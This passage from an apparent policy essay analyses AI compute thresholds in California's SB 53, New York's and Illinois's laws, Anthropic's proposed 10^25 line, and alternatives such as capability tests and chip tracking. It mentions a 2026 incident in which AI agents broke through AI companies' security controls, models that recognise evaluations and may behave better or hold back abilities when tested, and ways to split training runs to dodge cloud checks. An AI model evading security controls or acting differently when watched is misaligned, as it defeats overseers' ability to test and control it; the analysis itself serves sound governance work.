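- If it had kept the line at 10^26 but required reports of serious break-ins, OpenAI would have had to report the incident if the models were above the line.
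- If the models were below the line, OpenAI would have had to report only if lawmakers had changed both the incident definition and the threshold.

The compute line was therefore not what prevented a report in July, but it could prevent one after lawmakers fix the definition of an incident. This could happen with other developers too. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 operations.

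SB 53 still gives the state some other tools. A large developer must follow its own published framework, which has to cover the risks of using its models internally, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The developer's confidential summaries to the state might also mention risks that came up during testing. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. A reporting duty could warn officials and other developers within days of an incident, months before a lawsuit could punish the company.

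The gap is awkward for a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before lawmakers write stricter rules. The July incident provided just this sort of evidence, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but under the current definition that summary could omit the July incident, the best-known AI incident of 2026.

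### What the state, OpenAI and the November report proposed

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here most naturally means the statute's definition of an incident, rather than an amount of compute. That reading fits the statute, because the July events clearly fail at least three of its four tests.

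State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to have safeguards in place before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down. But it used the same compute threshold and added a cost threshold, so it would also have missed OpenAI's test models if they were below 10^26 operations.

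OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

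This wording would cover the July incident without requiring proof of injury or a billion dollars in damage. Because of the word "could", it might also cover a failed attempt. But it would not require a report if a model broke through OpenAI's own controls without harming an outside company. The request is also limited to frontier models, so the 10^26 line would remain unless lawmakers changed the definition of a frontier model too.

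Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites AI agents that worked to defeat the security measures of AI companies, and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. Newsom asked experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. The state's Government Operations Agency published the result on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

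The report goes much further than OpenAI in scope. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment. The report also recommends wider incident reporting, tested plans for shutting models down, state power to order a shutdown in an emergency, and authority to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

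| | Compute line | Reportable incidents | Models not yet released |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | 10^26 operations | Mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | Covered for incident reports |
| OpenAI's request | Still limited to frontier models | Would add conduct that could breach a third party's security | Would require monitoring during training and evaluation |
| November report | Baseline standards for all AI companies | Would expand reporting | Would require independent testing during training and development |

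The November proposals address all three supposed reasons for the gap, including the one that probably made no difference in July. If baseline standards apply to every AI company, a developer can't avoid them by training more efficiently or distilling a larger model. This would deal with the weakness that Newsom identified in his veto message and the Legislature acknowledged in SB 53.

It would also seriously risk covering too many companies. California has many AI companies, and most will never build a model that could help with a weapon or attack a network. Independent testing at every stage might be reasonable for OpenAI but ruinous for a five-person firm whose model sorts invoices. In the same veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. The governor's announcement refers to independent oversight for "powerful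 AI models", so lawmakers would still need a way to decide which models count as powerful. They could end up using a compute threshold again for the most expensive duties.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Legislature should also have the Department of Technology's first recommendations by then. These might conflict with the Government Operations Agency's document, because the department must keep the definition focused on the frontier while the agency wants basic rules for everyone.

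The incident definition is easier to fix than the compute line because lawmakers can describe the kind of event they want reported, and they now have several examples. If they require developers to report serious break-ins whatever the model's size, a small developer would have no extra work until a break-in happened. SB 53 already encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models. Making those reports mandatory would cover more dangerous events without requiring every developer to publish a safety framework.

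### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53, which Singer and colleagues describe as the inspiration for both. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency rules can also go out of date, as California's list of reportable incidents did within a year of the law's passage.

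The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps only if the event is reportable. If New York applies "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California does, a developer could keep a repeat of the July incident to itself there too.

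An early version of New York's RAISE Act handled distillation better. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, and the final version may not include the distillation clause.

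Even if it did, it would cover few of the models that cause concern. The teacher had to be a frontier model, trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million, so DeepSeek's R1 and its students would not have qualified. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24. The small student in the European example would have cost less than $1 million, and the fine-tuning for s1 cost about $20. The clause would have been most useful against a large company that used its own leading model to train a somewhat smaller one for sale. The teacher would usually make such a company subject to the law already, but the clause would have extended the company's duties to the student.

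Illinois differs most in how it checks what companies report. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California dropped this requirement from SB 53, where it would have started in 2030. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own framework and whether it has counted its compute correctly, if they have access to its training records. But a developer that never crosses the compute line would not be audited, even if its model were highly capable.

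## Frontier models trained below 10^26 and the dispute over a lower US line

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier, so the American state laws can miss models at or near it. Anthropic wants a federal threshold of 10^25 operations that applies only to large companies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objects that this threshold would eventually cover startups far from the frontier. The company-size conditions would exempt most startups, and they will matter more as 10^25 operations get cheaper.

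### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the statement on the day that Kaplan published the company's pretraining losses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that some of the models took considerably less than 10^26. backslashN reports a later clarification that the totals include post-training, so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning.

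Laboratories usually keep these totals secret, and McCandlish accepted that publishing even this much puts a lab at some competitive disadvantage. But Anthropic didn't give a total for any model, name the models above the line, or explain how it counted. "Most" is a weak claim on its own, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their flagships. The more important claim is that the group includes "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", though this could mean models that led for only a few weeks or in one field, such as programming.

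McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the pace of frontier AI progress less closely than people expect, because much recent progress came from better algorithms. As AI systems take on more algorithm research, he expects progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute an important foundation of AI research, but wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

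He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 line for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is doubtful, because California's narrow definition of a reportable incident would probably have excluded it at any line. Anthropic's federal proposal uses nearly the same definition, so a line at 10^25 would probably not have led to a report either.

### Which models were probably above the line

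The only detailed outside estimates come from a reply by Vladimir Nesov to backslashN on the discussion forum LessWrong. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. Nesov also thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than that, and that Opus 5 possibly was.

Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, partly by working out how large a model Anthropic could serve at a plausible profit per token. The disclosure led to a much lower guess. The bottom two rows of this table follow from the others by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token.

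| Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Assuming a model about a third smaller, with half as many tokens per parameter, lowers the compute estimate by three quarters. Both guesses fit what outsiders knew about Anthropic's prices, but one is three times the US threshold and the other is well below it.

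Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that a larger run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. These are one person's guesses, and Nesov's first guess for Opus was apparently four times too high. Still, it would be surprising if none of Anthropic's largest models had crossed the 10^26 line, since McCandlish said only that most of the models were below it.

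If Fable is above California's 10^26 threshold, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under the state's law and must publish and follow a safety framework. But the law requires reports only for new models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release an Opus model below it without a report.

### How a training run can land on either side

Training programs store numbers in 16 bits or, increasingly, in 8. The shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can do more operations on them per second. Nesov says the speedup is usually about twofold on older Nvidia chips and 4.4-fold on the new Rubin generation.

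In 85 days, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, perform 7.3 × 10^25 operations, the revised guess for Opus 4. If the developer used 8-bit numbers and kept the chips equally busy, it would pay for the same amount of chip time but perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American line of 10^26.

The developer can use the extra operations to train a larger model or to train on more text. But a regulator who knew only the number of chips and days couldn't tell which side of the line the run was on. The old MTOPS formula gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, while California's definition counts them all equally. Anthropic hasn't said which number format its totals refer to.

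The rules for what to count can make a similar difference. Suppose a developer pretrains the 450-billion-parameter model in the table and then uses a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning.

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8.7 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus 15 trillion tokens of synthetic data from a model of the same size | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
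| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, plus repeated calculations in pretraining | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes |

The European guidelines would include private synthetic data, but California's definition doesn't mention it. The repeated calculations in the last row come from a common way to save memory. The training program discards intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them, which can raise the computation from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The chips perform these extra operations, but the usual formula doesn't count them.

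Further pretraining between releases can also push a model over the line. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both probably continue to pretrain existing models. If the developer in this example added 2 × 10^25 operations this way, the next version would reach 1.07 × 10^26 even without the disputed items.

This matters when many important models are within a factor of two of the 10^26 line, as some of Anthropic's may be, but not for a model trained with 10^24 or 10^27 operations. Lowering the line to 10^25 would put the models now near it clearly above it. But it would then be less clear which side the leading open-weight models are on, since rough estimates put their training compute between 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations.

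### Better algorithms, or a line set too high?

Anthropic's disclosure fits two rather different accounts of what went wrong with the American threshold.

McCandlish says better algorithms now drive much of the progress, so a developer can make a leading model without a record-breaking training run. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes an employee of METR, the evaluation group, who also thinks compute efficiency, rather than absolute compute, is a very large part of faster AI research. Nesov thinks Opus 5 may have used less training compute than Opus 4.8. If so, ranking by training compute would put the newer model below the older one, as it probably would for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

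The other account is that compute still works as a rough ranking and lawmakers chose too high a number. Anthropic's strongest models probably also took the most compute to train. By Nesov's figures, Fable 5 used about four times as much as the Opus 4 models, so a regulator who ranked Anthropic's models by compute would still look at Fable first. When lawmakers chose 10^26, they had little evidence about how much compute it would take to produce dangerous abilities.

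The recent faster fall in OpenAI's loss, which Cotra and Denain analysed, doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because larger runs and better algorithms both lower the loss. Anthropic could largely settle the question for its own models by publishing the compute for each one, so that anyone could check whether capability still rises with compute from one model to the next.

Both accounts are probably partly right, and either way 10^26 is too high if lawmakers want to cover every leading model. The accounts differ on how long a lower line would last. Suppose a worrying ability takes 10^26 operations today. On the older estimate, the compute needed halves every nine months and would fall to 10^25 in 30 months. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. If developers repeated that every year, the drop to 10^25 would take 25 months. If the compute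 needed fell tenfold a year, as some people in the industry reportedly claim, it would take one year.

This also matters for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Under one proposal, called Plan A, developers would share their algorithms openly because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. backslashN worries that if frontier models take less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Another commenter on the same page adds that secret projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long.

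Nesov is less worried. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods give a threefold saving, another developer with those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match it. This would take 25,000 H100s almost four months at 40% utilization. A cluster of that size is hard to hide, though many companies can afford one.

### Improvements that work best in large runs

A threefold saving at Anthropic may not be threefold for other developers. Many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient.

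There is also evidence for this. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, increasingly outperformed an older design called the LSTM as models grew. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also worked much better on its large model than on its small one. But the two base models were trained with about the same compute, so that result shows the advantage of more parameters rather than of a larger training run.

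Scale dependence also makes progress at the leading companies look faster than it is for a developer with a fixed amount of compute. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The older methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But at 10^25 operations, the new methods only match what the older ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, which makes them 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. A regulator who used the 3.3 figure to predict what small developers could do would expect them to catch up too soon.

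If the gain in the mixture-of-experts example rose steadily between the two points, a training run ten times smaller would lose only about 23% of its efficiency, while one 100,000 times smaller would lose nearly three quarters. Scale dependence therefore makes it less likely that hobbyists will soon train frontier models from scratch, but it is much less of an obstacle for a well-funded company training just below a line of 10^26 or 10^25.

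It also protects less well against distillation, because a developer that trains on a frontier model's answers gets some of the benefit of the large training run without repeating it.

### Anthropic's proposal for a line at 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, according to IT之家. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for federal rules. The rules would apply to a company that develops models requiring more than that and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

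These companies would have to

- test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research
- publish a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months
- engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage
- protect their models against theft and monitor for attempts to distil them.

A government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if a company broke certain rules or its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would review the criteria for which companies are covered at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on capabilities.

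Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for stronger rules mainly on the grounds that models are now too dangerous for published safety practices to suffice. It cites Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Those findings support testing powerful models, but they don't show that the threshold should be 10^25. McCandlish's disclosure is better evidence for a lower threshold, since it shows that 10^26 misses some models that advanced the frontier. But it doesn't show that 10^25 is the right threshold either, and Anthropic hasn't published a calculation that does.

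In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft combines the 10^25 line with a $500 million revenue test. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the June ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

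Safety advocates objected mainly to other parts of the draft. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress had introduced in July.

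Overriding state law could matter as much as the compute line. If Congress set the line at 10^25 and barred states from regulating the same subjects, California might be unable to apply reporting or testing rules to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only with federal rules at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. After the leak, the company told lawmakers that the draft's wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

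### Anthropic's interests

McCandlish said a lower line might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the lower line and the current one. Anthropic can't check this because it doesn't know its rivals' compute totals, and the claim also makes its engineers look good. But the disclosure weakened a threshold that had left out many of Anthropic's own models.

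Anthropic could still gain from the proposal as a whole. California's law already requires it to publish a framework if even one of its models is above 10^26, so part of the work would be familiar. A large company whose best model is between 10^25 and 10^26 would have more to set up. Amazon may be one, since a rough estimate puts its Ergo model at 1.1 × 10^25. A single federal law would also spare Anthropic from dealing with several state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft reads as if business interests had won out over safety. That criticism is stronger for the parts on blocking models and overriding state law than for the lower line, which would bring more models under the rules.

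### Would the lower line catch startups?

In a 17 October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He conceded that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but thought that the draft as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he added that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line.

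Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure suggested that comparison was too large, at least for Anthropic. Most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the training compute of the proposed line, though Fable 5 used about thirty times the line if Nesov is right. Other laboratories may train larger models, but a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations can clearly be close to the frontier.

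Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer much of a barrier. Defenders of compute thresholds argue that the thresholds protect small developers, but they do so only while they are expensive to reach. If the cost of 10^25 operations halves every two years from Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about $7 million, it will be about $3.5 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2030, which many startups could pay.

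But Anthropic's proposal doesn't rely on compute alone. The following examples are invented, and assume that AI is each company's only source of revenue.

| Company | Largest model | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Covered by the June proposal? | "Large frontier developer" in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with an efficient model | 2 × 10^25 | $100 million | $300 million | No | No |
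| New laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Yes | No |
| Established software company | 1.2 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $600 million | Yes | No |
| Startup that has grown quickly | 1.5 × 10^25 | $600 million | $400 million | Yes | No |

The first company, the kind that Sacks says he wants to protect, would be exempt. The spending test also closes a gap in California's law, which exempts a rich laboratory from the heavier duties until it has large sales. Rijo mentions only the revenue test in the October draft. Without the spending test, the new laboratory would be exempt. The first startup would be too, if the bill requires a company to meet both the compute and the revenue conditions, as the June proposal does.

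Sacks's "eventually" is more persuasive for the last two companies. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, more firms will earn $500 million a year from it, and 10^25 operations will be a routine expense for them. The inflation adjustment won't offset that growth. The compute condition would then exclude few large firms, and the law might cover some whose models are years behind the frontier. But a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford a safety report, and the annual review could raise the line if too many harmless models crossed it.

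The rules for modified models need more work. Anthropic's proposal covers a company that "develops" models above the line, but it is unclear whether fine-tuning someone else's model counts. A startup that fine-tunes Kimi K3, for example, starts with a model that probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If fine-tuning counts, a successful software company could become a covered developer after spending a few thousand dollars on training. If it doesn't, a large company could add dangerous abilities to an open-weight model without having to test it. Europe's one-third rule is an attempt to deal with the same problem.

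*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than create an approval regime. Liability needs no compute threshold, and it costs a careful company little until something goes wrong. But a single large claim could bankrupt a startup that a big laboratory would survive, so liability isn't obviously easier on small firms. It also works badly for a disaster so expensive that no company could pay for it. Congress could combine liability with federal rules, since under Anthropic's June proposal a company that followed the rules could still be sued.

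## Proposals to repair or replace the threshold

Lawmakers could repair a fixed compute threshold by adjusting it regularly or by adding a separate limit for post-training. They could also replace it with rules based on a company's size, tests of dangerous abilities or a limit on pretraining loss. Tests work best for models that gain ability with little compute, but lawmakers would still have to decide which developers must run them, and training compute remains a convenient way to choose.

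Three models from earlier examples make useful test cases. Suppose that each turned out to be good enough at hacking to do serious damage.

| Test case | Training compute | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-billion-parameter student distilled from Kimi K3 | 1.2 × 10^24 | The small company that trained it |
| GLM-5 after an outside company adds 2.2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning | 1.01 × 10^25 | The outside company |
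| DeepSeek's R1 with a modern agent program and a large token budget | 3.9 × 10^24, unchanged since January 2025 | Anyone who downloads it |

### A line that moves

The simplest repair is to keep counting compute and update the threshold on a schedule, but schedules are easy to neglect. The Stanford study of the MTOPS limits recommended a review at least every twelve months, and the government then did not change its limit for three and a half years.

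A relative threshold avoids that by automatically setting the line at a fixed share of the largest known training run, for example a tenth. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold of this kind to cover only 14 to 16 models a year, about as many as Erben and colleagues thought the European Commission should watch closely.

A cost test, like the $100 million condition in SB 1047, also adjusts automatically. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote for Hyperdimensional in late 2024, points out that such a test effectively raises the compute threshold as compute gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, and would buy twice as many in 2026 and eight times as many in 2030.

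Both rules keep the number of regulated companies small, but a model doesn't become less dangerous because someone else has trained a bigger one. Suppose Fable 5 is the largest known run, at Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's next run uses 1.5 × 10^27. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise from 3 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 models, at perhaps 9 × 10^25, would no longer be covered, though they hadn't changed. Developers also keep their compute totals secret, so a regulator would need the power to demand them before it could calculate the threshold.

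To keep covering models of the same ability, a compute threshold would have to fall over time. According to Ball, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the number used to train GPT-4.

Before choosing a schedule or a formula, lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the threshold should follow the frontier, and so rise over time, or follow a particular danger, and so fall. All three test cases are far below a relative threshold of 3 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^24 would cover them, but also a great many harmless models. It would also come too late for R1, because people already have the weights.

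### Separate limits on post-training

Adding post-training compute to the total doesn't help much when a small amount of it makes a big difference. A law can instead set a separate threshold for post-training, as SB 1047 did. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a new covered model. That threshold was high, at about 14 times the compute used for reinforcement learning in the GLM-5 example.

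MIRI's proposed international agreement sets much lower limits. The agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely, and Ruiloba Portilla lists three limits at its centre:

| Limit | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | Developers must declare larger training runs, get approval and accept oversight |
| 10^24 operations | No larger training runs |
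| 10^23 operations of post-training | No larger post-training runs |

The post-training limit would stop the modified GLM-5, which exceeds it by a factor of 22. It would also have stopped R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took about seven times the limit. The small student would also be stopped, because its pretraining alone took more than 10^24 operations.

But a developer doesn't have to pretrain a student. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5, and distilling R1 into a model like that takes only about 10^21 operations. That is a hundredth of MIRI's post-training limit and a tenth of the level at which developers would need approval. If the limits apply to each run separately, as Ruiloba Portilla's summary suggests, a developer could distil a capable reasoning model without telling anyone. A limit low enough to cover such runs would be hard to enforce, because a single H100 at 40% utilization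 performs 10^21 operations in about a month.

A fixed limit on post-training compute is also looser for smaller models. With 10^23 operations, a developer can fine-tune GLM-5 on about 420 billion tokens, or a 10-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion. Europe's one-third rule avoids that problem but allows very large changes to large models.

Giving R1 better tools adds nothing to the compute a training threshold counts, because it involves no training. This gap would matter more than it does now if governments banned larger training runs. People who wanted more capable systems would then put their effort into agent programs and inference, and models trained with more than 10^24 operations would already be in circulation. Ruiloba Portilla thinks training thresholds remain workable despite inference, but says they should allow for the jump in capability it can bring. In practice, that means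 setting the threshold lower than the danger of the trained model alone would suggest.

### Why a ban needs a better measure

A reporting rule can work with a rough estimate of training compute. If the estimate is off by 30%, the margin the European Commission accepts, a developer may file an unnecessary report or fail to file a required one. Under a ban, the same error can determine whether a project worth millions of dollars is legal. A reporting rule can also rely largely on honest companies' declarations, while enforcing a ban requires finding the people with the most reason to lie.

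*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what that would take. Inspectors would have to enforce the rules at monitored data centres, track every new AI chip and find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could police monitored data centres even at a low limit, since they can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. But the search for undeclared data centres fails as the limit falls.

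Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips perform 10^24 operations in three days. A hidden cluster of 80 chips would need a year to do the same, but it would draw less than 1% as much power and could fit in an ordinary building. Knowing who owns the chips helps only partly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% to specific facilities. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, so a government with inspectors and informants would do better.

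If inspectors track all new chips, the hidden stock can't grow, so finding hidden chips is mostly a problem when the agreement begins. It's still a serious problem, because a few hundred missing chips would be enough.

Splitting a run among several data centres would make it even harder to detect. Hyperdimensional points out that if cloud companies have to check only customers who rent enough compute to train a regulated model, a developer can avoid the check by renting a quarter of it from each of four companies. Ball wasn't worried that the leading laboratories would do this. A reporting rule may be good enough if those laboratories comply, but a ban has to work against everyone else too.

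### Duties for the company

Governments could regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems instead of counting the operations used to train each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company's spending on AI research, for example, could trigger duties that apply to its work as a whole.

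Anthropic's disclosure makes this more attractive. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any single training run. It would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A per-model count can miss much of that compute, but the company's total spending includes it. Nobody would have to argue about whether a teacher model or a discarded specialist belongs in the total. The duties could also continue after training, so they would apply when a company gives an old model better tools or uses an unreleased one internally.

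*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among serving customers, safety work and research on making models more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then reduce the share that goes to capability research, in one illustration from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

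Rules based on a company's size or spending work badly when the danger comes from a small developer. They would cover the distilled student if a company the size of Google released it, but not if a ten-person startup released an identical model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, R1's compute cost about $3 million, while the research-spending test that Anthropic proposed for federal law starts at $1 billion a year. Staff, experiments and failed runs would have added a lot to DeepSeek's bill, but the total could still have been far below $1 billion.

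Open weights create a further gap. A large developer would have to assess its model before release, and lawmakers could require it to consider how others might modify the model. After release, a company that trains GLM-5 further or a person who connects R1 to hacking tools would usually be too small for the rules to apply.

A spending threshold can also cover the wrong large companies. A retailer might spend a billion dollars a year on recommendation software that couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Having to file basic reports would do the retailer little harm, but requiring it to adopt the security measures appropriate for a model like Mythos would make no sense. The heavier duties would have to depend on what a company's models can do.

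### Tests of dangerous ability

A capability trigger bases the duties on what a model can do. The law, or a regulator acting under it, specifies a dangerous ability and a test for it, such as completing a simulated attack on a company's network, and the duties begin when a model passes. Any of the three test cases could trigger them, because it doesn't matter whether the ability came from pretraining, distillation or a better agent program. A model trained with 10^27 operations would not trigger them if it can't do anything dangerous.

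Capability test results come late, however, so with a capability trigger alone, the duty to protect a model from theft might begin only after a thief had copied it. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but a base model's score can be a poor predictor of what it will do after a few weeks of reinforcement learning.

The score also depends on the tester. AISI's experiments with larger token budgets suggest that a developer who stops a test too soon can honestly but mistakenly report that a model is safe. Chance affects the score too. Suppose the law sets the trigger at half of a set of 71 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. A model that solves 45% of such tasks on average would still reach the trigger about one time in five. More attempts and more tasks would reduce the effect of chance, but a developer close to the trigger could still reasonably dispute the result.

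Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects this awareness to increase further as base models improve, and today's main methods of alignment auditing to work less well. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2 scored highest of four recent Claude models on evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a test might behave better in it than in use, or hold back an ability, but neither would change the count of compute used to train it.

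In the three test cases, much depends on who does the testing. The student's developer might never run a hacking test unless the law required one. Z.ai could test GLM-5 thoroughly before release and still learn little about what another company's reinforcement learning would add. Someone would have to retest R1 whenever tools improved, and DeepSeek has no particular reason to do so.

A government could do the repeat tests itself. At about $3,600 for a set of hacking tests like AISI's, testing the 20 most popular open-weight models four times a year would cost around $290,000 a year in computing, plus the testers' salaries. If R1 did become dangerous, the government couldn't recall it, but it could warn software companies and hospitals. Those warnings would be useful, though the testing would be closer to monitoring than to regulation.

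### A limit on pretraining loss

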